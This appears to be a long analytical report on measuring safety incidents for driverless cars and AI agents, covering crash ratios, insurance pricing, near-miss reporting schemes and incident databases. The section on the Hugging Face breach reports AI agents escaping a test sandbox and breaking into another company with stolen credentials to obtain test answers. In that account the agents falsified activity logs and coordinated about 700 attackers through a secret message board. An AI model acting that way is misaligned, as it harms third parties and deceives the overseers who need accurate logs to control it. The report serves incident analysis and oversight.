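Most operators do not publish their mileage, but their crashes can still be informative. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used quasi-induced exposure, which treats the blameless parties in crashes as a sample of the traffic. Jang took the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and divided the number in which the driverless car struck another vehicle by the number in which it was struck. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash between two cars has one of each. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was similar at 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

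The ratio would mislead if automated cars caused other drivers to hit them. Suppose a car braked so abruptly that other vehicles hit it twice as often as they hit human drivers, and it hit others at 24% of the human rate. Its ratio would be 0.12, the same as for a car that was hit at the normal rate and hit others at 12% of the human rate. The first car's braking would be causing crashes, but the method would count those crashes as evidence that it drove a lot.

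Jang checked whether abrupt braking was distorting the ratio by looking at whether the automated car was stationary at the moment of impact. In several kinds of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven vehicles in the same position. When vehicles travelling in the same direction sideswiped each other, for instance, 65% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. But in rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. Jang concluded that the data did not show such a distortion.

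This is a weak test, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. A better test is how often other vehicles rear-end automated cars per mile. If abrupt braking were a serious problem, this rate should be higher than for human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found it was 40% lower.

Waymo's larger data set is less favorable to its cars, but it does not suggest a serious problem either. Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries through June 2026, where human drivers would have had 169. The human driver would have been struck from behind in about half of those 169, or 85. If Waymo's cars were struck in eight out of nine of their crashes, as Jang's ratio implies, they were struck 78 times. By this estimate, other vehicles run into the back of Waymo's cars almost as often as they run into the back of cars driven by humans. Abrupt braking could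 still cause some of these crashes if Waymo's cars avoid others that human drivers would not.

Jang's paper also identifies two ways the federal records can mislead researchers. Waymo files its driverless crashes as having no operator, while Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, filed them as having a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes with no operator gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a poor sign of serious harm, because companies collect automated cars that cannot continue on their own, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did.

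### Crash reports that operators write

The company whose car crashed supplies the description in each federal crash report. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. Jang instructed it to consider only how the vehicles made contact and to ignore fault, then compared the model's answers with a separate part of the report, in which the company records where each vehicle was hit.

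According to those records, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, of which the model identified only 7. Relying on the model would have lowered the estimated share of crashes in which the automated car struck the other party from 10.7% to 4.1%. Jang attributes this to the model's tendency to follow operators' descriptions of crashes despite its instructions. Jang used the contact records to calculate the ratio of 0.121.

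A company that asks a language model to assign fault based on its incident reports could have the same problem, especially if the team responsible for the agent writes the reports. The model's errors would mostly favour whoever wrote the report, so they would not cancel out over many incidents. Simply counting the incidents an agent was involved in is harder to bias this way, though a company can still leave an incident out.

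The IIHS researchers used the same kind of description to judge who was the main contributor, though they may have read more critically than the model did. If they also recognised only 27% of the cases in which the automated car was responsible, Waymo's cars would have been the main contributor to about 37 of their 64 crashes instead of 10. Their rate would still be about two-thirds below the estimated rate for human drivers.

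### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Teoh and colleagues, the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injuries. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month. NHTSA later reached a consent order with the company because Cruise had failed to report the crash fully.

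The human driver started this crash, and an investigator who had to blame one party would probably choose that driver. Cruise's car would then be recorded as not at fault, even though the pedestrian would probably have been less badly hurt if the car had not dragged them. A count of involvements would include the crash, but it would not distinguish it from one in which a driverless car did not contribute to the harm. Somebody had to investigate what the car did after the first impact to learn what harm it had added.

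According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), Cruise had earlier claimed that over its first million driverless miles its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 94% fewer in which its car was the "primary contributor". A crash like the one in October would count towards the first figure but probably not the second.

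Chen and Shladover, using data that ended two months before the crash, reached a different conclusion about Cruise. They found that its driverless cars in San Francisco had more crashes per mile than Uber drivers, while Waymo's had fewer. They also suspected that the human benchmark behind Cruise's figures had counted some crashes twice, which would have made its cars look better. Their own benchmark came from 2020, when the pandemic may have made traffic unusual, and they considered their samples too small to show whether the automated cars were more or less safe than human drivers. The higher rate was a reason to look more closely at Cruise, but nobody could have predicted from it that one of the company's cars would drag a pedestrian.

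### Pricing liability in a new city

An insurer has to price insurance for a driverless fleet in a new city before the fleet has any record there. Jang's pricing paper addresses this with credibility weighting, which pulls each city's crash rate towards the average for all cities. The paper uses data on 648 Waymo crashes reported between June 2025 and April 2026.

| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Weighted estimate |
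|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

The weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate. Jang measured the variation in crash rates within each city and found that they differed a lot between quarters and between software versions. Phoenix's 134 crashes therefore get much less weight than they would if crashes varied only by chance. A city's record from last spring may be a poor guide to its crash rate next spring.

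Some of that variation may come from errors in the mileage. Jang divided Waymo's total miles among the cities according to their shares of all its driving up to the end of 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months. But Waymo was expanding quickly there, and judging by its figures, its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026. The true figure for the eleven months was probably at least 12 million, which would bring Austin's rate down to about 6, close to the average. Credibility weighting happened to correct most of this error because it gave Austin's record little weight.

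For cities where Waymo had no usable record, Jang trained a model to estimate how similar cities are from their road layout, population, travel habits and past crashes. The forecast for a new city draws most on the cities it resembles. Boston's forecast draws mainly on San Francisco, and Denver's on Austin and Phoenix. The median forecasts were 1.2 crashes per million miles for Boston, 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami. The ranges were very wide, from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami.

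These medians look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.9. The formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, but in the same model, the version running in about 99% of the crashes raises the expected rate about sixfold. Including that effect would give medians of roughly 7, 6 and 4, which are much closer to the existing cities' rates. An insurer would also need to replace reported crashes with liability claims, which are less than a tenth as common.

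To test the approach, Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than one that gave every city the same rate. Adding information about which cities resembled each other did not improve the predictions further, but with only four cities the test could easily have missed a real benefit. Jang estimates that detecting one reliably would take about twelve cities.

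## Near-miss reports and AI incident databases

AI agents have nothing comparable to the crash reports and mileage figures for driverless cars. Most of what the public knows about their failures comes from voluntary disclosures, news stories and researchers' demonstrations, usually with no record of how much work the agents did. Aviation and drug safety have relied on similar material for decades.

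### How aviation collects near misses

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. Another aircraft passes at a safe distance, and perhaps nobody else notices the mistake. The pilot can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file reports. NASA's analysts read each report, phone the reporter if something is unclear, and remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a database.

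NASA does not decide who was at fault and cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, credit this separation with much of the trust that pilots and airlines place in the system. The FAA cannot use a report in enforcement, with some exceptions, mainly for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, the reporter can still avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but only if they filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA accepts the report whether or not the violation was deliberate.

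ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, but they can't be used to calculate how often any kind of event happens. Suppose 1,000 pilots climb too high each year. If 20% of them report it one year and 30% the next, the number of reports rises by half even though safety hasn't changed. Nobody knows the percentages, and they probably differ between kinds of event, because pilots have most to gain from reporting a violation that someone else may have noticed. NASA combines several reports of one event into a single record, which prevents double counting but doesn't account for events that nobody reports.

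The system has also been hard to copy. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. With so few members, the number of reports could jump because one large railway signed up.

### Near misses as a forecast

Safety engineers collect near misses partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, used the same number in 1931, when he proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. He concluded that all three had the same causes and that preventing the small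 events would therefore prevent the large ones.

If this were true, near misses would largely solve the problem of short records. In the fleet of coding agents described earlier, an agent's record of 4,000 tasks got a weight of only 17%. If near misses were 100 times as common as incidents and always rose and fell with them, the agent's near-miss record would get a weight of 95%, and the company could use it to forecast the agent's incidents with some confidence.

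The main criticism is that small and large events often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had made it look fairly safe, but that rate mostly reflected hazards such as slips and falls, which have little to do with explosions. Similarly, a coding agent that often misnames files may be no more likely than others to delete a database. Heinrich's idea depends on the same strong assumption that Bates and Neyman made about light and severe accidents.

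The number of near misses can also fall while the danger rises. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent makes 100 such attempts in 10,000 tasks and its permissions block 99 of them. The company records 99 near misses and one incident. If an engineer then loosens the permissions so that they block only 90, and the agent behaves as before, the company records 90 near misses and ten incidents. Near misses have fallen by 9% while incidents have risen tenfold.

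The total number of attempts, including blocked ones, better measures what the agent tends to do, while the share blocked better measures the company's defences. Bouke counts an attempt as out of scope "regardless of intent", so nobody has to establish what the agent was trying to achieve. But few organisations publish both numbers. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety, and none recorded everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts. The defences may also affect the agent's behaviour, since a blocked agent may try again or give up.

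### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft reporting scheme for AI agents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names ASRS as a model and says SAFE's purpose is to learn from incidents and near misses rather than assign blame. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft.

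Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. These include an AI system entering another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report such an event even if its agent had believed it was in a simulation.

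A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish the basic facts within 30 days when appropriate, and describe its repairs within 90. It would also have to keep evidence including the agent's instructions, tool calls and permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the software connecting an agent and its tools to an aircraft's flight recorder. ASRS, the system SAFE imitates, relies mostly on what people write down afterwards, so SAFE could have better evidence.

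Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that SAFE may be most useful for near misses. A breach makes the news, but an agent that tests a boundary and fails usually leaves no public trace, even though other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

SAFE lacks ASRS's legal protection. The draft has no safe harbour, a rule that would shield companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose. TinyFish's critical blog post, *flight recorders without immunity*, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that keeps a complete record of its agent's mistakes may therefore be preserving evidence for someone who wants to sue it. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, gives this as a reason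 companies have contributed so little to public collections. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a claimant in a product liability case has to establish harm, and an honest incident report may do that for them.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The companies with the most to report may be less willing. Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft appeared.

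### The Hugging Face breach and reporting thresholds

Legal reporting duties have a different weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI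 traced it to its own testing.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing in August, the state official Jonathan Snow said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law's definition, summarised in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, has four parts:

- a catastrophic risk that has materialised
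- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring or control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The first three depend on severe harm, and the breach did not kill or injure anyone. The fourth excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. I am less sure that the exclusion settles the matter, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the law would have required a report only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

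Other rules would have treated the breach differently.

| Rule | What makes an event reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, among other events | Reportable |
| California's SB 53 | Severe harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | Probably not reportable |
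| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it |

The last two rows draw on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which found that no AI breakout had clearly met the American states' definition by the end of November. The European Commission has said, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The EU's AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's report insufficient and began looking into the breach.

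None of these laws makes reporting depend on a finding of fault. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a report in California must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not who was to blame. However, the reporting threshold is so high that a public record built from these reports might show zero incidents for every developer, in which case it could not be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

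The wording of a threshold can also create loopholes. Wei and Heim describe a study of state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Some companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. According to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), New York's law has a further gap. It selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, so it can miss a cheaper model acting as an agent with powerful tools.

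### One involvement or 700

People at first believed one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside investigation led by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the number at about 700. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard test. About 1,200 of them found a secret message board one agent had created, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that took over the board assigned jobs to the others, and that roughly 700 eventually joined the attack.

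This could count as one involvement, because there was one attack, or as 700, because 700 agents took part. Suppose OpenAI ran 30,000 agents. Counting each attacker gives an involvement rate of 2.3% per agent. If agents acted independently, a company running 100 of them on the same test would have a 91% chance that at least one would attack somebody. Bouke points out that this calculation fails when agents influence one another. In the extreme case, where either all of the agents attack or none do, the chance for 100 agents is still 2.3%.

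The agents on the message board were not independent, and many of the attackers might never have attacked without instructions from another agent. It therefore makes more sense to count one incident when estimating how often such attacks will happen. This follows the earlier rule of counting each cause once. It is also more stable, since the number of incidents was one both before and after METR's investigation, while the number of known attackers rose from one or two to 700. Koopman's method of dividing a road death among vehicles would also work here, with each attacking agent assigned 1/700 of an incident.

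The number of attackers still matters for judging how far an attack spreads once it has begun. If all the attackers used the board, about 58% of the agents there joined in. A company planning to let agents communicate would want to know this figure as well as the number of attacks, so a record of the breach should give both the number of incidents and the number of agents in each.

### What the AI catalogues count

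Several organisations collect AI incidents from public sources, and their totals differ partly because they count different things. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares some of the main collections with its own.

| Catalogue | What it counts | Main sources | Does the agent's intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms involving any kind of AI | Public reports | No |
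| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards involving any kind of AI | News stories, grouped by event | No |
| METR's catalogue | Agents deliberately acting against a user's intentions | METR's tests and developers' documents | Yes |
| Agent Incident Registry | Harms and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents | 17 kinds of public source | No |

If the cottage company's lost bookings became public, they would fit all of these except METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which would include them only if the coding agent had known that it was deleting the live database against the engineer's wishes. That catalogue is useful for studying deception and overreach, but it leaves out harmful accidents.

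METR had listed 44 incidents by June 2026. It had found 18 in its own tests, 24 in public documents and two in anonymous contributions from companies. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A developer that publishes detailed reports will supply more incidents than one that publishes nothing, so these figures can't establish whether Anthropic's models misbehave more than others. METR also listed only the most interesting of the more than 100 successful cheats in its own tests.

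### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry describes how agents were involved in more detail than the other catalogues. Kumar and colleagues searched incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and other sources, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. A campaign gets one record however many victims it has, so the attack by 700 agents would normally count once.

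Each record has one of four causal roles, which describe what the AI system did, not whether it was at fault. Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether the harm was *realised*, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. If a researcher shows that an agent could leak data, the harm is not realised unless somebody's data leaks.

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
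| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| A researcher only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

In the cottage example, the coding agent would be in the first row because it ran the script. If the manager had run the script after reading a mistaken review, the event would belong in the third row. Assigning these roles does not require deciding who was to blame, but it still requires judgement. Kumar and colleagues marked the role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so it is unknown how often two people working independently would agree.

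Many of the records concern physical machines such as driverless cars, so Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers only the 336 in which a generative AI system, such as one built on a language model, acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage depends mainly on how the events became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm.

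| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 336 | 81 (24%) |

The first two groups consist almost entirely of harmful events, probably because journalists and victims seldom publicise attacks or failures that hurt nobody. The other two consist almost entirely of weaknesses that researchers found before any harm occurred. The 24% is an average of the two kinds. It would have been about 15% if researchers had disclosed twice as many weaknesses, with the same small share causing harm, and 83% if they had disclosed none, although agents would have done almost the same damage in each case.

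One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues give a statistical interval of 20% to 29% for the share in the full collection, but this describes only uncertainty within that collection, not the risk of using an agent.

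The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, which act only when a user asks, and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. This gap is largely due to the types of record included, since 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in six of seven cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. These rates are almost the same, so the registry cannot show that autonomy is dangerous, although it may well be.

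The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But 92 of the registry's records describe safety failures with no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands on their own. A developer that relied only on InjecAgent would not test for these failures. That gap exists however common the failures are, so the registry's uneven sources matter much less here. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

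### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not give an involvement rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, writes that if reported AI harms doubled in a year, AI systems might be failing more often, people might be reporting or detecting more of the failures, or companies might be using twice as much AI. The number of incidents alone would not show which explanation is right. Santoro regards driverless cars as the one field of AI that largely avoids this problem, although even there the public depends on companies to volunteer their mileage.

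In healthcare, Santoro suggests three possible units of exposure. Suppose a hospital has 12 adverse outcomes in a year among patients whose care involved AI.

| Unit of exposure | Number in the year | Adverse outcomes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference: every output, whether or not anyone sees it | 400,000 | 0.3 |
| AI-assisted decision: every recommendation that a clinician responds to | 6,000 | 20 |
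| Patient encounter: every visit in which an AI system is active | 2,000 | 60 |

The first unit captures everything the system does, but most of those outputs have no effect on anyone. If the hospital set its software to recalculate each patient's risk every five minutes instead of every ten, the number of outputs could double and the rate would halve, without making any patient safer. The third unit is the easiest to estimate from existing records, but it treats a visit in which AI scheduled an appointment the same as one in which it suggested the diagnosis.

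The second unit seems the most informative for judging advice, since it counts the occasions when the system could have influenced care. Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not log these decisions but could be changed to do so. The hospital would still not know how many of the 12 outcomes would have happened without AI. To estimate that background rate, it would need to compare the assisted decisions with similar unassisted ones.

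The kind of work matters as well as the amount, as with the cottage company's two coding agents. Bouke estimates from developers' published figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved.

### Comparing reports without exposure

Drug regulators have long had this problem, because doctors and patients report only some side effects and regulators often don't know how many people took a drug. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a similar system of adverse-event reports for AI. One way to analyse such reports is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs.

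The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a shared database holds 40 reports about one coding agent and 400 about all the others.

| | Data deletion | Other incidents | All reports | Share that are deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This agent | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| All other agents | 30 | 370 | 400 | 7.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 30% divided by 7.5%, or 4.0, so deletions make up four times as large a share of this agent's reports as of the others'. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 7.2, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if the reports are independent. This agent would easily meet a common rule in drug safety, which treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth examining when there are three or more reports and the difference is statistically significant on a standard test.

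The ratio does not show that the agent deletes data more often than others, because the agents may have done different amounts of work.

| | This agent | All other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **If this agent did 2,000 tasks and the others 20,000** | | |
| Deletion reports per 10,000 tasks | 60 | 15 |
| All reports per 10,000 tasks | 200 | 200 |
| **If this agent did 10,000 tasks and the others 20,000** | | |
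| Deletion reports per 10,000 tasks | 12 | 15 |
| All reports per 10,000 tasks | 40 | 200 |

In the first case, the agent has four times as many deletion reports per task as the others. In the second, it has slightly fewer, and deletions stand out only because it has so few other incidents. The ratio is 4.0 in both cases because it equals the agent's relative rate of deletion reports divided by its relative rate of all reports. The number of tasks appears in both rates and cancels out, so the ratio can be calculated without exposure data, but those data are still needed to tell the two cases apart.

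Under-reporting also leaves the ratio unchanged on average if an agent's users report the same fraction of every kind of incident, even if that is only a tenth. Selective reporting can change the ratio. After one of an agent's deletions becomes famous, people might become twice as likely to report others. If that had raised this agent's deletion reports from six to 12, the ratio without the publicity would have been about 2.4. A developer could also lower its agent's ratio by reporting additional trivial incidents. With 80 extra reports of formatting errors, deletions would be only 10% of the agent's reports and the ratio would fall to 1.3.

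A high ratio may also reflect the kind of work the agent does, for instance if customers use it mainly to maintain databases. Comparing the agent only with others that maintain databases would help, provided the reports record what each agent was doing. The reports should also be of the same kind, since mixing researchers' demonstrations with real losses would distort the ratio, as it distorts the registry's 24%.

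A ratio of 4.0 is therefore a good reason to read the 12 deletion reports and check whether they share a cause, such as a faulty database tool. It would not justify ranking the agent below its rivals or penalising its developer, even if every report were accurate.

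## Arguments over leaving blame out of the count

Anyone who publishes a safety record has to decide which incidents to include, and in the driverless-car industry this has become a public dispute. According to Koopman, who wants every crash to count, some of the industry's supporters, especially Waymo's, want to count only at-fault crashes. A company that keeps records on its AI agents faces the same choice, and most of the same arguments apply.

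### A car that other drivers keep hitting

Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder or less predictably than people do, so human drivers keep running into the back of it. The driver behind usually gets the blame. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and are at fault in two, while the robotaxi has eight and is at fault in none. The robotaxi would have a perfect record if only at-fault crashes counted, but its passengers would have good reason to prefer a count of all crashes, by which it is twice as dangerous as a human driver.

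Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, had a problem of this kind. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly, leading to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). The vehicles could brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox updated the software, then formally recalled 258 of its driving systems in March 2025.

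Some fault rules used in research could miss this problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, generally does not count a car as at fault if it is stationary or if another vehicle hits it from behind. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also excludes rear-end collisions from its at-fault rate. A developer who chose software by such a score alone could end up with software that behaves like Koopman's robotaxi. The first benchmark always counts the car as at fault for hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, so its rule is partly a choice about what to discourage.

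Defenders of fault-only counting can reply that the problem is a crude rule for assigning fault. If a car's braking helps to cause crashes, a competent investigator will say so, as NHTSA did with Zoox. This is a good reply, but investigators have to know about crashes before they can investigate them, and a regulator that collected only at-fault reports might not have heard of the two Zoox crashes.

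Koopman also argues that companies improve what they measure, so a company that counts only at-fault crashes has less reason to make its cars better at avoiding crashes when other people make mistakes. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe an example based on a real crash. At night, a driverless car began a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. It had predicted that the other car would slow down and turn, because that car was in a turn-only lane. The other car was speeding and went straight on. The driverless car stopped in its path, and people were hurt. The company considered the other driver more at fault, so it did not think the crash should count against its car. Koopman and Widen point out that the driverless car could have waited. They would let a company call its car blameless only if the car's share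 of the fault was negligible, perhaps a few per cent.

Companies have other reasons to avoid crashes, including repair costs and the fear of losing customers. Waymo, the largest operator, already publishes the broader count. Koopman answers that rivals struggling to catch up may be less scrupulous. That is plausible, but Koopman gives no example of a company neglecting defensive driving because of how it counted crashes.

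### Companies and courts as judges of fault

A count of only at-fault crashes also depends on who assigns fault. Supporters argue that a robotaxi's sensors record far more about a crash than human witnesses could, which should make fault easier to establish. Koopman agrees that the data exists but objects that the company holds it, does not usually release it, and has a strong incentive to blame someone else.

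The companies' written descriptions are a poor substitute for that information when judging fault. Jang found that they give a slanted account of which vehicle struck the other. They also omit facts that the companies record elsewhere on the same form. In 512 crashes, the company had named a police agency on the form. Working from the descriptions, Jang's language model judged 240 of these crashes not serious enough to report to the police, and 237 of those 240 descriptions never mentioned the police. The model also judged 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated to be minor because the description left out the airbag.

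Companies may also call a crash unavoidable, implying that it was not their fault. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, by Koopman, discusses a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026, causing a minor injury. Once a child steps out, a car may be physically unable to stop in time. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have responded earlier to the risks of driving near a school.

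Courts are more independent, but they are slow, and settlements often hide who was at fault. Koopman says settling lets a company "literally buy their way out of admitting fault". A pedestrian with moderate injuries may not find a lawyer, because too little money is at stake, and some victims have to go to private arbitration instead of court.

In 2023 families sued the health insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had systematically denied care that doctors had approved. The company replied that human reviewers made every decision and that the algorithm was only a guide. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that the case was still going on. A record limited to proven faults would have had nothing to include from this case after about three years.

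Insurers settle most claims without waiting for a court, so their judgements of fault could be used instead. Koopman thinks these judgements may be fairly consistent for collisions between vehicles, where each side usually has an insurer, but less consistent when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian who has no insurer. Independent investigations using the sensor data could address many of these objections, but no system exists for investigating routine crashes this way.

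### Dividing a death among vehicles

Koopman's alternative gives every vehicle in a fatal crash an equal share of the deaths, so a robotaxi in a three-vehicle crash gets a third of them whether or not it caused the crash. This seems too lenient if it did and too harsh if it did not.

Koopman defends equal shares by arguing that a fatality rate is normally all deaths divided by all miles, so the shares have to add up to the number of people who died. Assigning deaths only to vehicles at fault would omit deaths that were nobody's fault. Koopman calls equal shares the only method that works, but shares of 80%, 20% and 0%, based on fault, would also add up to one death. The advantage of equal shares is that they can be assigned without establishing fault.

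The method understates how safe a careful driver is. Suppose every fatal crash involves two vehicles, one of them at fault. A driver who never causes a fatal crash still gets half a death for each one they are in. The average driver gets the same amount from other people's mistakes and an equal amount from their own. The careful driver's total is therefore half the average, as a reader noted in a comment on Koopman's article, and it can fall further only if the driver also avoids crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.

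At about 100 million miles, Koopman put Waymo's total at 0.47 deaths, counting a third of a death from a three-vehicle crash and a seventh from a seven-vehicle crash, and called this roughly comparable to a figure of 0.63 for human drivers. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers have at least one fatal crash over a distance in which they average one. Waymo's total is better compared with the average number of deaths, which is about 1.35 per 100 million miles at the national rate Koopman and Widen cite. Waymo's total would be roughly a third of that.

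Koopman recognises that two crashes are too few to establish this. A national average is also a rough benchmark for cars that drive mostly in cities. Koopman and Widen report that fatality rates in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest.

### What a party can change

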